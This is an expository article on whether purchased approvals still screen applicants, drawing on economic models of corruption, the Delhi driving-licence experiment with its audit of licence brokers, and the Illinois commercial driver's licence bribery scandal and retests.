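# Do purchased approvals screen anyone? Field evidence from driving licences, pollution tests, public jobs and building permits

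## What an approval is meant to screen, and how a bribe can change it

An approval is an authorised person's decision that an applicant, object or action meets a standard and may go ahead. Driving licences, vehicle emissions certificates, building permits and appointments to public posts are examples. The approver may be an official, a private inspector or an employee of a firm. Other people then rely on the decision without repeating the assessment. Drivers at a junction, for example, assume that an examiner has tested the other drivers.

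A purchased approval is given because somebody paid the approver, directly or through an intermediary, regardless of the merit of the case. The payer may still be qualified, and a competent driver who bribes an examiner for a licence does not make the roads more dangerous. The danger comes from false passes, which are approvals of people or things that fall short of the standard. Counting false passes requires an independent re-test, a second check of merit by someone with no stake in the first decision.

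If 90% of candidates who can drive pass the driving test, and 10% of those who cannot, a qualified candidate is nine times as likely to get a licence as an unqualified one. This ratio is the test's screening power. If the ratio were 1, having a licence would be no evidence that someone can drive.

### Paying for speed and paying for the pass

Some bribes are speed payments, which buy faster handling of an application that must still succeed on its merits. Governments sometimes sell faster handling openly. Banerjee, Hanna and Mullainathan (2012), in *Corruption*, note that citizens of the United States and India can legally pay extra for quicker passport services. Other bribes buy the approval itself. Bardhan (1997), in *Corruption and Development*, reports at second hand that Russian has a word for each kind, with *mzdoimstvo* meaning taking money for what an official ought to do anyway and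 *likhoimstvo* meaning taking money for what he ought not to do.

Scholars argued for decades over which of these forms bribery mostly takes. The economist Nathaniel Leff argued in 1964 that corruption can allow a better course when a government has chosen a bad policy. Aidt's *Economic Analysis of Corruption* recounts his example, the control of food prices in the early 1960s. Chile's officials enforced a price freeze and production stagnated, while Brazil's corrupt officials sabotaged one and production rose. The political scientist Samuel Huntington added in 1968 that a rigid, over-centralised bureaucracy is worse for economic growth if it is also honest. Lui's *An Equilibrium Queuing Model of Bribery* (1985) supported this favourable view with a formal model in which customers bid for places in a queue. Those whose time is worth most bid highest, which minimises the average cost of waiting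 for a given number of people in the queue. On the other side, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, citing an Indian government committee of 1964, argued that officials create delays to attract bribes. Lui answered that a slower queue drives customers away, so the official often gains nothing by slowing it. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny shifted the argument to the number of officials taking bribes. In their model, as Bardhan explains it, if an applicant needs permits from two agencies, each agency sets its bribe without regard to the other's sales, so bribes per permit are higher and fewer permits are sold than under a single bribe-taker. Their *Corruption* (1993) also argues that the need for secrecy makes bribery more costly to an economy than taxation.

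Much of this dispute does not address whether applicants deserve approval. The official in Lui's queue gives a gift to every customer who reaches the front, and nobody can fail, so Lui's result applies to speed payments but not to tests. The related argument about government contracts, that the firm with the lowest costs can afford the largest bribe and so wins, has the same limit. Bardhan observes that it fails when the official lets in unqualified applicants who are willing to pay a lot, and that nobody would accept such bidding for university places.

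In *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006) ask which rules a bribe gets around, a question that fieldwork can settle. Bribing to speed up the paperwork does society little harm, but bribing to skip the driving test may do a good deal. Their experiment in Delhi found that one payment can do both.

### How many of the approved are unqualified

Three numbers determine what a licence is worth as evidence. Let q be the qualified share of applicants, a the approval rate of the qualified and b the approval rate of the unqualified. The unqualified share among those who hold an approval is then

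(1−q)b / (qa + (1−q)b).

The formula divides the number of unqualified applicants who are approved by the number of all applicants who are approved. Screening power is a/b. The table applies the formula to 100 applicants, 60 of them qualified (q = 0.6), starting with the driving test above.

| Who pays | a | b | Approved | Unqualified among them | Screening power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.9 | 0.1 | 58 | 4 (7%) | 9 |
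| Every unqualified applicant | 0.9 | 1 | 94 | 40 (43%) | 0.9 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 1 |
| Only the qualified | 1 | 0.1 | 64 | 4 (6%) | 10 |

When everyone buys, the approved group is the same as the pool of applicants, 40% of whom are unqualified. The outcome in the second row is worse. All 40 unqualified applicants get through, as they would with no test, and the only people turned away are six of the 60 qualified applicants, who still take an imperfect test. Learning that someone holds this licence should therefore make a stranger slightly less confident that the person can drive, even though society has paid for the examiners.

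Much less bribery than this still does serious damage. If one unqualified applicant in four buys a pass and the other three take the test without paying, b rises from 0.1 to 0.325 and the unqualified share rises from 7% to 19%. In the last row, bribery instead makes the licence slightly more informative than an honest test would, because good drivers pay to escape an arbitrary failure. A count of bribes therefore can't be used as a count of false passes.

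The arithmetic assumes a fixed pool of applicants, but in practice the pool changes. Once a licence is for sale, fewer people have a reason to learn to drive before they apply. Bertrand and colleagues write that people will pick the level of skill that suits them privately. If q drops to 0.4 and everyone buys, 60% of licence holders cannot drive. A working test also deters some people from applying. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, an unqualified person stays away when the chance of slipping through, multiplied by what the licence is worth to him beyond its price, is no greater than the cost of sitting the test. Suppose the licence is worth 100 to him after the fee and the test passes one bad driver in ten. His expected gain is 10, so he stays away if he values the lost day at 10 or more. The comparison between a corrupt test and no test is therefore exact only if the same people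 would apply under both.

### Corruption as a product of the task

Banerjee and colleagues define corruption as an official breaking a rule for private gain, and they link the form it takes to the official's task. In their model, an official hands out a limited number of slots, such as licences, hospital beds, jobs or contracts. Applicants differ in how much society gains if they get a slot, how much they want one, and how much they can pay. The official can test applicants to tell them apart. Testing takes up both sides' time, but longer tests catch more of the unqualified.

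This set-up distinguishes four kinds of misconduct that people tend to lump together in ordinary speech. Bribe-taking means charging more than the rules allow. Shirking means skipping a test that the rules require, and red tape means testing more than they require. Misallocation means that the wrong people get slots or that slots go unused. Which of these occur together depends largely on whether the people society wants to serve are also the ones who want a slot most and can pay most for it.

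| Do the deserving want the slot more? | Can they pay more? | Example in Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Road contracts for efficient builders |
| No | Yes | Subsidised condoms for people at high risk of HIV |
| Yes | No | Hospital beds, food for the poor, government jobs |
| No | No | Driving licences, escape from a jail sentence |

Selling road contracts to the highest bidder can get them to the right firms, and the state may need few rules. Driving licences are the opposite case, assuming that bad drivers want a licence more because the police are more likely to stop them. Without rules, the official would skip the test and sell to whoever pays most, which here means unqualified drivers. The state therefore requires a test and caps the price. An official who ignores both rules can charge more and avoid the work of testing. The result is bribery, shirking and false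 passes, but no red tape.

Some officials will obey the rules and others will not, because officials differ in how much they stand to lose by breaking a rule, and the state cannot observe this. If it could, it would write rules that no official found worth breaking. Instead, it has to choose between a strict test, under which some officials will sell slots, and a lax rule such as a lottery, which fewer officials will break but which gives some slots to unqualified people even when the official is honest. According to the paper, the absence of bribery therefore does not prove that the system is working well. The old argument that bribes make bureaucracy work better holds in one special case of the same model. If a government insists for political reasons on giving a good away free, and officials ration it by tedious testing, a bribe that replaces the testing can leave everyone better off.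 In the paper's analysis, this can happen only where the government did not choose its rules to maximise welfare.

The model applies whenever an employer cares who gets the slot and the employee who hands it out cares about the money, so the approver doesn't have to be a civil servant.

### Four questions to put to each case

*Does the price depend on merit?* An approver who fears that approving an unqualified applicant will cause him trouble later has reason to charge that applicant more. Some unqualified applicants will then refuse to pay, which keeps b below 1. If everyone is charged the same price, as drivers and non-drivers were by Delhi's licence brokers (private intermediaries who obtain licences for a fee), the payment sorts people only by their willingness and ability to pay.

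A superior can check some requirements later, such as a minimum age or a waiting period, because documents or dates in the file will reveal a breach. The file doesn't show whether the applicant could drive on the day of the test. Bertrand and colleagues cautiously suggest that this difference determines which rules a bribe can bend. If they are right, corruption will tend to remove the substantive test but leave the paperwork requirements in place, so a corrupt office's files may look perfectly in order.

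*Who chooses and pays the approver?* Banerjee and colleagues assume that applicants meet officials at random, and they acknowledge that much depends on this assumption. If applicants can choose, a competent driver can look for an honest examiner and an incompetent one can look for an examiner who sells passes. Competition between officials, a remedy that the economist Susan Rose-Ackerman proposed in the 1970s, may well lower bribes. That helps people who are paying for something they are entitled to, but where the bribe buys the pass, lower bribes mean more false passes. An inspector who lives on fees from the people he inspects may give false passes even without a bribe, since each refusal risks losing him a customer.

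*Do the qualified or the unqualified pay more readily?* The second and fourth rows of the arithmetic above differ on this point. Bad drivers plausibly want licences more than good drivers do, but that is an assumption, and it does not carry over to every kind of approval. A strong candidate for a government job may gain more from the post than a weak one, and both may lack the cash to pay for it up front. Selling posts, such as health jobs, therefore need not fill them with the least able.

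### Why hardly anyone counts false passes

The official record doesn't help, because the bribe bought a clean entry in it. Asking people helps little more. Those who paid have reason to hide it, and opinion is a poor measure of corruption. Banerjee and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Olken's study of a roads project, where a 10% rise in missing expenditure was associated with a rise of only 0.8% in the probability that a villager believed there was any corruption. Even if people answered honestly about bribes, a survey would show how much they paid but not whether they could drive.

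An official record can be checked against a separate measurement of the same thing, as economists have done for public spending. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson compared Uganda's central spending on a school grant with what schools received, and found that the average school got about 20% of it. Olken priced the materials and labour in finished roads and found that about 24% of reported spending was missing. Checking an approval this way means testing again, which is expensive. Somebody has to find the licence holders, persuade them to sit a second examination, and hire an examiner who gains nothing from the result. Without a second test, a bad driver may go undetected until they have an accident.

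A re-test of licence holders alone can still mislead. If 7% of them fail, the examiners may have screened well, as in the first row of the table, or they may have approved everybody from a pool in which 93% could already drive. To tell these apart, a researcher also needs to know how well the applicants could drive, and ideally to follow them from the day they apply. A false pass doesn't prove a bribe either, because an overworked or incompetent examiner also lets bad drivers through. The researcher therefore has to find out whether money changed hands and whether anyone gave the test at all.

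## Delhi driving licences: a randomised experiment and an audit of brokers

In 2004 and 2005 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, followed 822 men in Delhi as they tried to get a licence to drive a car. It promised some of them money for getting the licence quickly and gave others free driving lessons. When the men came back with their licences, it gave them a surprise driving test. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues analysed the results, which covered what the men had paid, which official steps they had gone through and whether they could drive. They circulated a working paper in 2006, and some figures changed in the journal version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007).

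### The applicants and the surprise test

Delhi required drivers to get a learner's licence and then a permanent one. For the learner's licence, applicants had to be at least 18, submit a medical certificate and proof of age and address, pay Rs 360 (about $8), and pass a colour-blindness test and a written test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Between 30 and 180 days later, they could apply for the permanent licence, which cost another Rs 90 and required a road test at a Regional Transport Office. Those who failed had to wait seven days before trying again. The city had nine of these offices, and applicants had to use the one for their own district, so they could not choose an easier one.

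Between June and November 2004, recruiters stood outside four of the offices and approached men who had never held a licence. They excluded women because every woman in a pilot study had dropped out, compared with 40% of the men. Bertrand and colleagues report that the team began asking for identification after its first session because a few people complained that someone else had signed up in their name. Participants averaged 24 years old, and about half were students. The results may not hold for women, older applicants or people who would refuse to join a paid study.

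The team randomly assigned the men to a comparison group of 202, a bonus group of 295 and a lesson group of 325. All of them received Rs 200 at once and were promised Rs 800 for completing a final survey. The comparison group only had to get a licence and report back. The IFC offered the bonus group a further Rs 2,000, more than a third of the average monthly salary among the men with jobs, if they got the permanent licence within 31 days of the temporary one. It offered the lesson group up to 15 free half-hour driving lessons, starting immediately. The bonus made men more eager to get a licence quickly, and the lessons made them better drivers. If the licensing office screened well, the lessons should have greatly raised a man's chances of getting a licence, while the bonus should have helped only if it led him to practise.

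An accredited driving school, separate from the schools that had given the lessons, ran the surprise test. Its examiners did not know which group each man was in. They first asked him to tell the accelerator from the brake, point out the clutch and describe the gears. If he got any of this wrong, he failed automatically and did not drive. The others drove on the road and earned points for starting the car, changing gear, signalling, turning and parking.

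The study's failure rates count only automatic failures, so they leave out men who knew the pedals but drove dangerously. They could also include men who drove tolerably but described the gears badly, since one wrong answer was enough to fail. The lessons presumably taught the vocabulary along with the driving. The men's own reports suggest that such wrongful failures were not common. Among licence holders in the comparison group, 61% failed automatically, and 49% told the surveyors that nobody had ever taught them to drive.

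### Who got a licence and who could drive

The first two percentages in each row come from the working paper. Multiplying them gives the share of the whole group who got a licence but could not drive. The last column shows the share who got a licence and passed the surprise test.

| Group | Got a licence | Licence holders who failed the surprise test | Licensed non-drivers in the group | Licensed men who passed |
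|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 37% | 61% | 23% | 14% |
| Bonus | 65% | 69% | 45% | 20% |
| Lesson | 45% | 11% | 5% | 40% |

The prospect of a Rs 2,000 bonus roughly doubled the share of people who got a licence but failed the surprise test (false passes), from 23% in the comparison group to 45% in the bonus group. Most of the increase came from the larger number of licences, as the bonus group was 28 percentage points more likely to get one. If its licence holders had failed the test at the comparison group's rate of 61%, instead of 69%, false passes would still have made up 40% of the group. The higher failure rate accounts for the remaining five points, but the eight-point difference in failure rates is not statistically significant (the standard error is six points). The difference in driving scores is not significant either.

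Later accounts sometimes lose this distinction. In their own field study of corruption, Reid and Weigel (2019) describe the people offered the bonus in Delhi as worse drivers on average, which is more than the working paper's figures support. The abstract of the published Delhi article claims only that members of the bonus group were more likely to get a licence without knowing how to drive. That can be true of the whole group even if the licence holders in both groups drove equally badly.

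The published article reports higher licensing rates than the working paper. Marginal Revolution University's *Corruption in driver's licenses*, an online lecture based on the article and transcribed on Amara, gives 71% for the bonus group and 48% for the comparison group. Quartz's *Indians bribe their way through driving tests*, an extract from a book on corruption, gives nearly the same figures. A different denominator probably explains most of the change, since excluding men who missed the follow-up surveys raises the working paper's rates to 70% and 47%. The lecture also gives a failure rate of 65% for the bonus group, compared with 69% in the working paper. Multiplying 71% by 65% gives 46%, so the estimate of false passes in the bonus group hardly changes.

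The team lost track of 13% of the comparison group and 15% of the lesson group, but only 4% of the bonus group, whose members had more money to collect. Some untraced men in the comparison group may have got licences, but even if all of them had, the group's licence rate would be only about 52%, well below the bonus group's 65%. The groups also differed by chance in driving experience. Before the study, 35% of the bonus group had driven a car at least once, compared with 25% of the comparison group and 11% of the lesson group. Bertrand and colleagues adjust for this difference, which works against their findings because the lesson group drove best at the end despite starting with the least experience.

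The bonus worked partly by getting more men to try for a licence. In the bonus group 84% applied for a temporary licence, against 63% in the comparison group, and among men who tried, the bonus group's advantage falls from 28 points to 17. Better driving does not explain the remaining 17 points. Of the bonus group's licence holders, 77% said that nobody had taught them to drive, and 39% had no confidence in their own driving, against 23% in the comparison group.

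The lesson group provides the best evidence on whether the offices rewarded ability. Of the men in this group who got a licence, 60% had taken the free lessons, attending 12 on average. The group's failure rate was 50 points lower than the comparison group's. Yet among men who tried for a licence, 59% of the comparison group got one, and the lesson group's success rate was only five points higher, a difference no larger than its standard error.

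These numbers allow a rough estimate of the offices' screening power, the ratio of approval rates defined earlier. Suppose the share of men who could drive was about the same among those who tried for a licence as among those who got one, so that 39% of comparison-group applicants and 89% of lesson-group applicants were competent. A 50-point rise in the share of competent applicants then raised the success rate by five points, which implies that a competent applicant had about a 65% chance of getting a licence and an incompetent one about 55%, for a ratio of 1.2. Allowing only for sampling error, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.85 to 1.6. The honest test in the earlier illustration had a ratio of 9.

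Bertrand and colleagues did not measure accidents or observe how the men drove on the road. At the end of the study, the IFC offered free lessons to the men who had not already had them, which may have made some of them safer drivers. Some men with licences may not drive, but the researchers argue that applicants presumably want to, since Indians do not use the driving licence as a main form of identification. An honest test would not have kept every bad driver off the road, because many people drive without a licence. Before the study, 88% of the men had driven a two-wheeler and 3% had a licence for one.

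### Buying the pass through a broker

Seven of the licence holders (2%) had paid a bribe directly to an official, so a survey that asked about bribes to transport office staff would have found almost none. Most had hired a licence broker instead. The share was about 78% in both the comparison and bonus groups, and 59% in the lesson group. Indian law forbids the trade, but brokers are easy to find. When one of the researchers asked a rickshaw driver in another Indian city to take her to the place where one gets a driving licence, he took her to a broker. In Delhi, brokers had approached 86% of the men who got a licence, and the average man had met 2.7 of them.

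Brokers saved their clients time. In the comparison group, licence holders without a broker spent about five hours at the transport office over three trips and spoke to nearly eight officials. Those who used a broker spent about two hours less, made roughly one trip fewer and dealt with half as many officials. Most broker users also skipped the driving test, so they were not just making a harmless payment for speed. Among licence holders in the comparison group, 94% of those without a broker took the official road test, compared with only 12% of those with one. Quartz gives 23% for broker users in the published article and 89%, apparently for the men without a broker. In both sets of figures, most broker users never took the test.

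The price makes it hard to believe that clients were paying only for convenience. At the average wage of about Rs 40 an hour, the two hours saved were worth Rs 80, but clients paid their brokers about Rs 600. Bertrand and colleagues estimate that learning to drive would have cost about Rs 1,800, made up of 20 hours worth Rs 800 and Rs 1,000 in fees. Buying a pass was therefore cheaper than qualifying for one, unless a person valued driving well for its own sake. Brokers could thus bring people who had not learned to drive into the pool of applicants, a change that the earlier arithmetic had to leave out.

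Nobody saw a broker pay an official. The researchers infer the payments from the size of the fees and from officials' willingness to waive a legal requirement for brokers' clients. In the later audit, brokers told the actors in 81% of the conversations that they would handle all the bribes. The inference is needed to call the false passes purchased approvals, but not to count them, because an official who skips a compulsory test breaks the rules whether or not he gets a share. The researchers suggest that officials prefer to be paid through brokers because taking money from applicants on the spot would be too visible and an angry applicant might report them.

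The men who hired brokers were also worse drivers. In the comparison group, 69% of them failed the surprise test, against 31% of the licence holders who had not used a broker. This gap does not measure the effect of brokers on driving ability, because the researchers assigned the bonus and the lessons at random but the men chose whether to hire a broker. Those who could not drive had an obvious reason to hire one. The gap is also uncertain, since only about 16 licence holders in that group had obtained theirs directly. If it is real, a licence obtained directly was better evidence of ability than a bought one, because better drivers were more likely to apply without a broker. A stranger presumably could not tell which kind of licence a driver had.

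The bonus group stood to gain Rs 2,000 from getting a licence quickly, but spent only Rs 16 more than the comparison group's average of Rs 1,127. In Lui's model of a corrupt queue, people whose time is worth more pay more for a better place. In Delhi, the men in the bonus group instead went to brokers sooner. Two-thirds of their broker users hired one at the start, compared with 45% in the comparison group, and they got their permanent licences about 18 days faster.

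### An official test that took no account of driving

More than half of the broker users in the comparison and lesson groups had begun the process on their own. Some of those who began on their own took the official road test, so Bertrand and colleagues could compare its results with those of the surprise test. They count a man as successful if he got his licence after taking the official test once, without using a broker.

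| Men who began without a broker and took the official test | Succeeded at the first attempt | Failed the surprise test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 65% | 35% |
| Bonus group | 67% | 44% |
| Lesson group | 68% | 12% |
| Men who took the free lessons | 70% | 6% |

The share who could not drive varied from 6% to 44%, but the success rate barely changed. Of the men who failed the surprise test, 74% had succeeded in the official one, compared with 65% of those who passed the surprise test. Dividing 65 by 74 gives a screening power of 0.88, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each applicant.

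The sample is too small to prove that examiners favoured bad drivers. The working paper's percentages imply a comparison of roughly 36 men who failed the surprise test with 97 who passed it, so the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.1. That range includes 1, but not the ratios expected if the official test had screened these men well. A stricter surprise test cannot explain the result, because the men who failed it had got basic questions about the pedals and gears wrong, and about three-quarters of them had passed the official driving test on their first attempt.

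A more serious problem is that all these men eventually got a licence. Anyone who failed the official test and gave up is missing, and if the missing men were mostly bad drivers, the official test was better than it looks. This bias is limited, because by the end of the study only 71 of the 822 men had a temporary licence but no permanent one. Twenty-six of them took the surprise test, and the reported percentages imply that eight failed, so most could drive. If ten non-drivers had failed the official test and then given up, including them would lower the success rate of non-drivers from 74% to 58% and raise the ratio to 1.1, which is still very weak screening.

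Competent drivers could not be sure of passing the test. About a third of them failed to get a licence at the first attempt and had to wait at least another week. Many who had started without a broker then hired one. When surveyors asked these men why they had switched, 42% of those in the lesson group cited failing the written or road test, compared with 13% in the comparison group. Only 4% of those in the lesson group mentioned speed. Men who knew more about driving at the outset did not get their licences faster either. In the comparison group, each extra correct answer on a nine-question quiz before the study was associated with waiting about five more days for the licence, perhaps because better-informed men persisted longer without a broker.

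Bertrand and colleagues conclude that examiners failed people arbitrarily to send them to brokers. Under a fair test, good drivers have little reason to pay for a pass, so brokers can sell only to bad drivers and people in a hurry. When good drivers also risk failing, they too have a reason to use a broker. Among licence holders in the lesson group, 89% could answer the examiner's basic questions, yet more than half used a broker.

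Laziness could also produce arbitrary results, since an examiner who ignores the driving might pass and fail people more or less at random, with no plan to profit. The researchers find this explanation unconvincing. They argue that an examiner already sitting in the car would need almost no extra effort to notice that an applicant cannot drive. Officials also did more work for applicants who came without a broker, because they at least gave them the test. If officials had only wanted to avoid work, they could have passed everybody.

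This argument makes it likely that examiners fail people deliberately, but their motive remains unclear. The researchers themselves point out that an examiner who fails a good driver sends him to a broker, whose payment may go to a different official. Each examiner who fails people at random therefore helps his colleagues as much as himself. For the practice to last, the officials would need to coordinate or at least care about one another's income. The study has no direct evidence of either.

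If the researchers are right, Delhi departs from the model of Banerjee and colleagues described earlier, which predicts bribery and skipped tests for driving licences but no red tape. Sukhtankar and Vaishnav (2014), reviewing research on corruption in India, note that the ability to drive is a reasonable condition for a licence and that bribery may encourage officials to create red tape. In Delhi, the driving test was the useful part of the regulation, and officials turned it into an obstacle for people who had not paid. The paperwork was lighter than the men had expected. Comparison-group members who got a licence made 2.5 trips to the office, while the men had expected about seven.

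### What brokers would sell and what they refused

After the main study, the IFC sent six trained actors to 224 brokers to find out which rules applicants could pay to get around. The actors were Hindu men of college age, similar in height, weight and dress. Each day an actor received one of six scripts at random. In the baseline script he had all his papers and could drive. In each of the others he had one problem, such as being unable to drive and having no time to learn. He recorded whether the broker could still get him a licence, and the price after bargaining.

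| Actor's problem | Brokers who could still help | Average final price |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | Rs 1,278 |
| Cannot drive | 100% | Rs 1,341 |
| No proof of age | 81% | Rs 1,607 |
| No proof of residence | 50% | Rs 2,563 |
| Needs the licence in under 30 days | 8% | Rs 1,975 |
| Cannot come back to the office | 5% | Rs 1,595 |

Every broker who heard that the actor could not drive offered to get him a licence anyway. The price was about Rs 60 higher than in the baseline, a difference that is not statistically significant. This suggests that officials did not expect trouble from approving people who could not drive.

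Brokers found the other problems harder to solve. Half of them turned away a man without proof of residence, and the rest wanted about twice the baseline price. Almost none could shorten the 30-day wait or let him skip the visit to submit his forms and be photographed. The actors recorded brokers' promises but did not buy licences. However, the experiment suggests that the promises were accurate. Broker users did get licences without taking the road test, and the bonus group waited about 30 days on average, the legal minimum. The men in that group had a strong reason to get their licences sooner if they could, but their brokers apparently did not get them far below that minimum.

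Bertrand and colleagues' explanation depends on what a superior can check afterwards. Proof of age and the waiting period are verifiable rules, because a superior could find a breach in the file. He could not reliably tell from the file even whether the applicant took the road test, and after an accident it would still be hard to prove that the applicant had driven badly during the test. The researchers compare this with a newspaper campaign in Uganda, which gave parents the information they needed to monitor local officials and greatly reduced corruption in schools.

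The audit is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and they did not test it directly by varying how closely officials were supervised. Some of the differences probably have simpler causes. For example, a broker cannot easily supply a photograph of a client who will not turn up. A superior could check both proof of age and proof of residence, yet 81% of brokers could manage without proof of age and only 50% without proof of residence. The cost of obtaining false papers might explain that gap and the higher prices. The figures for the hardest requests also come from few brokers. The average price for a licence in under 30 days is based on about three quotes, because only 8% of the roughly 37 brokers given that script could arrange one.

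It is also unclear how closely anyone was checking. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report on Government of NCT of Delhi of 2005* (2005) found that the transport department had spent more than Rs 7 million on a failed plan to link its headquarters and zonal offices by computer. Senior staff at headquarters therefore could not readily check a district's licence records from their computers. If fear of discovery did protect the waiting period, the possibility that someone might later inspect the papers must have been enough.

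The explanation also assumes that the superiors are not taking a share of the bribes. If they are, even a breach that is obvious from the file carries no risk. Bertrand and colleagues take the brokers' refusals as a sign that collusion in Delhi did not reach the top, since otherwise money could have bought an exemption from any rule.

In Delhi, a licence was better evidence that its holder had waited 30 days than that he could drive. The researchers expect the same pattern wherever an official's superiors can check other requirements but not the one that protects the public. One way to enforce that requirement is to make the test leave a record, which India later tried with driving tests scored by sensors.

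## Testing again: Illinois truck drivers and India's sensor-scored driving tests

In the late 1990s Illinois ordered thousands of truck drivers to retake their tests after a federal investigation, Operation Safe Road, found that staff in the state's licensing offices were selling passes. The investigation began in 1998 and concerned the commercial driver's licence (CDL), which drivers of heavy trucks and buses in the United States must hold. In India, several cities have since replaced the driving examiner with sensors and cameras, and far fewer applicants now pass. Unlike the Illinois retests, the Indian systems test new applicants, so they provide evidence about earlier approvals only by comparison.

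### How the Illinois offices sold passes

Under national standards that took full effect in April 1992, applicants for a commercial driver's license (CDL) must pass a written test and a driving skills test. In Illinois, the secretary of state is responsible for these tests. George Ryan was elected secretary of state in 1990 and governor in 1998. In 2000 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the trucking regulator within the US Department of Transportation, formed a panel to review the CDL programme. The panel's report, *Evaluating Commercial Driver's License Program Vulnerabilities* (2000), includes a chronology of the criminal cases.

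Applicants paid middlemen called sponsors, who did much the same job as Delhi's licence brokers. Some worked for driving schools or trucking companies. Sponsors gave part of the money to people inside a licensing office, who made sure the applicant passed. A retired employee of the secretary of state's office took $600 from an undercover postal inspector at her home and sent him to the assistant manager of the Melrose Park office, outside Chicago. Prosecutors alleged that staff at the McCook office gave whole groups the answers to the written test in a private area. A supervisor at the state's transport department allegedly lent its trucks for rigged road tests. *License To Scam?*, a CBS News report by Orr, describes a Polish-language advertisement in New York magazines that guaranteed a licence for $1,350.

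Other applicants went to Florida. Prosecutors charged an instructor at a driving school there with signalling the answers during the written test, and a colleague with passing the same applicants without giving them the road test. The drivers could then exchange the Florida licence for an Illinois one, because states normally accept each other's licences.

The approvers often received small sums. DOT OIG's *Former State Licensing Examiner Sentenced in Illinois CDL Case* (2001) reports that one examiner collected just over $24,000 in hundreds of bribes, probably averaging little more than $100 each. The manager at Melrose Park admitted taking more than $75,000.

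Some of the money went into Ryan's campaign fund. Employees told the FMCSA panel that they thought raising money for statewide elections would help their careers, and one McCook manager raised more than $25,000 for Ryan. Bertrand and colleagues argued that brokers in Delhi had trouble getting round rules that a superior could check, but superiors in Illinois had a reason not to check. State residence was a rule they could have checked. Orr reports that more than 150 applicants proved residence by giving the address of the same motel, around the corner from a licensing office. Sorting the files by address would have revealed this, but the panel found that Illinois ran no check for multiple licences at one address. It also found no record of visits to the offices by middle or upper management.

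By October 2000 prosecutors had indicted 39 people and convicted 28. The investigation later spread to state contracts, so the final totals include people who had nothing to do with driving tests. Indiana Daily Student's *Former Illinois governor convicted of racketeering* (2006) puts the number charged at 79, and the U.S. Department of Justice counts 75 convictions, including more than 30 of public officials and employees. Ryan was sentenced to six and a half years for fraud, racketeering and other offences. Prosecutors did not charge him with selling licences, but they said he had shut down investigations into the sales (Schaper, 2006).

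### What happened to the drivers who were called back

Illinois could trace suspect licences to the office and examiner that issued them. Ryan ordered the first retests in 1998, and his successor, Jesse White, ordered more. Florida made its own list after the fraud there was discovered. The FMCSA panel recorded what had happened to the drivers by October 2000.

| Suspect drivers | Number | Retested and given a CDL | Retested and given only an ordinary licence | Licence revoked | Pending |
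|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois list, still in Illinois | 1,276 | 612 (48%) | 261 (20%) | 386 (30%) | 17 (1%) |
| Illinois list, in other states | 211 | 49 (23%) | 91 (43%) | 62 (29%) | 9 (4%) |
| Florida list, still in Florida | 1,214 | 215 (18%) | 205 (17%) | 794 (65%) | 0 |

In Illinois, 51% of the suspect drivers lost the right to drive heavy trucks, excluding 17 pending cases. In Florida, 82% did. These are the best counts available from either state, but they don't measure false passes, because the panel did not separate drivers who failed a test from drivers who never came to take one. It also did not explain why some drivers ended up with an ordinary licence, although presumably they had failed the commercial test or given up on it.

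The results also depended on which state ran the recall. New Jersey gave new CDLs to all 26 suspect drivers who had moved there from Illinois, while Pennsylvania revoked the licences of all 16 whose cases it settled itself. The two states probably handled the recall differently, since the drivers' abilities are unlikely to have differed that much.

Press reports give lower figures than the panel. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Illinois Requires CDL Retests* (2001), White had retested 1,752 drivers by April 2001, and about a third had failed or refused. The sources may be using different definitions, since a third is close to the panel's 30% for revoked licences in Illinois. Heavy Duty Trucking's earlier report, *Illinois License Scandal Broadens* (1998), covers 522 graduates of Chicago's Mega Driving School, whose top instructor prosecutors had charged. Ryan gave them five days to retake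 and pass the written test, but 22% did not appear and 11% failed.

These percentages amount to about 115 absentees and 57 failures, so about 14% of the roughly 407 people who took the test failed. The share of the whole group who could not have passed is between 11%, if every absentee would have passed, and 33%, if none would have.

Absentees were probably weaker drivers on average than those who came, because a driver who needs a CDL to earn a living and knows he can pass has a strong reason to turn up. But five days is short notice for someone who may be several states away with a load. Others may have changed jobs or moved and no longer needed the licence. When Illinois recalled another 80 drivers in 2001, Heavy Duty Trucking noted that some were in the country illegally and would probably lack the documents to get a licence legally. Such a driver might stay away however well he drove.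 It would therefore be a mistake either to count every absentee as a false pass or to leave them all out.

### The comparison that Illinois did not make

A failure rate of 14% is hard to interpret without knowing how many honestly licensed truckers would fail the same test at five days' notice. The study guide ran to 192 pages, and a driver who passed fairly some years earlier could have forgotten much of it. If 10% of honest drivers would fail, the Mega graduates did only four percentage points worse. The panel's Illinois figure is stronger evidence of a difference, because 51% of the suspect drivers lost their CDLs. Even if 30% of honestly licensed drivers would have lost theirs in such a recall, the gap would be 21 percentage points.

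A comparison group of honestly tested drivers would also have included some unqualified people who passed. The head of a truckers' association told the panel about an applicant who failed 27 times, passed on the 28th and then had an accident. If an unqualified person has a 10% chance of passing each time, as in the earlier illustration, he has about a 95% chance of passing within 28 attempts. In August 1999 Illinois began making applicants wait after every three failures.

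Illinois allowed some employers to give the road test to their own staff. Federal rules required the state to check these outside examiners, either by sending state employees to take the test from each of them or by retesting a random sample of the drivers they had passed. The panel found that Illinois apparently did neither. Retesting a random sample would have come close to providing the missing comparison, because it would have shown how often drivers who were under no suspicion failed a second test.

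The suspect lists probably also contained many drivers who had paid nobody. An instructor at Mega Driving School admitted arranging about 15 fraudulent permits in just the last weeks of the scheme, while Ryan recalled 522 of the school's graduates. By April 1999 investigators had identified more than 400 improper licences and permits at McCook and Melrose Park. Transport Topics' *Illinois to Retest More CDL Holders* reports 3,400 drivers recalled by that July, though Heavy Duty Trucking's *Illinois Pulls CDL After Trucker Refuses Retest* (1999) had already reported more than 4,000 in May. If most of those recalled had earned their licences, the failure rate among buyers could have been far higher than the rate for the whole list.

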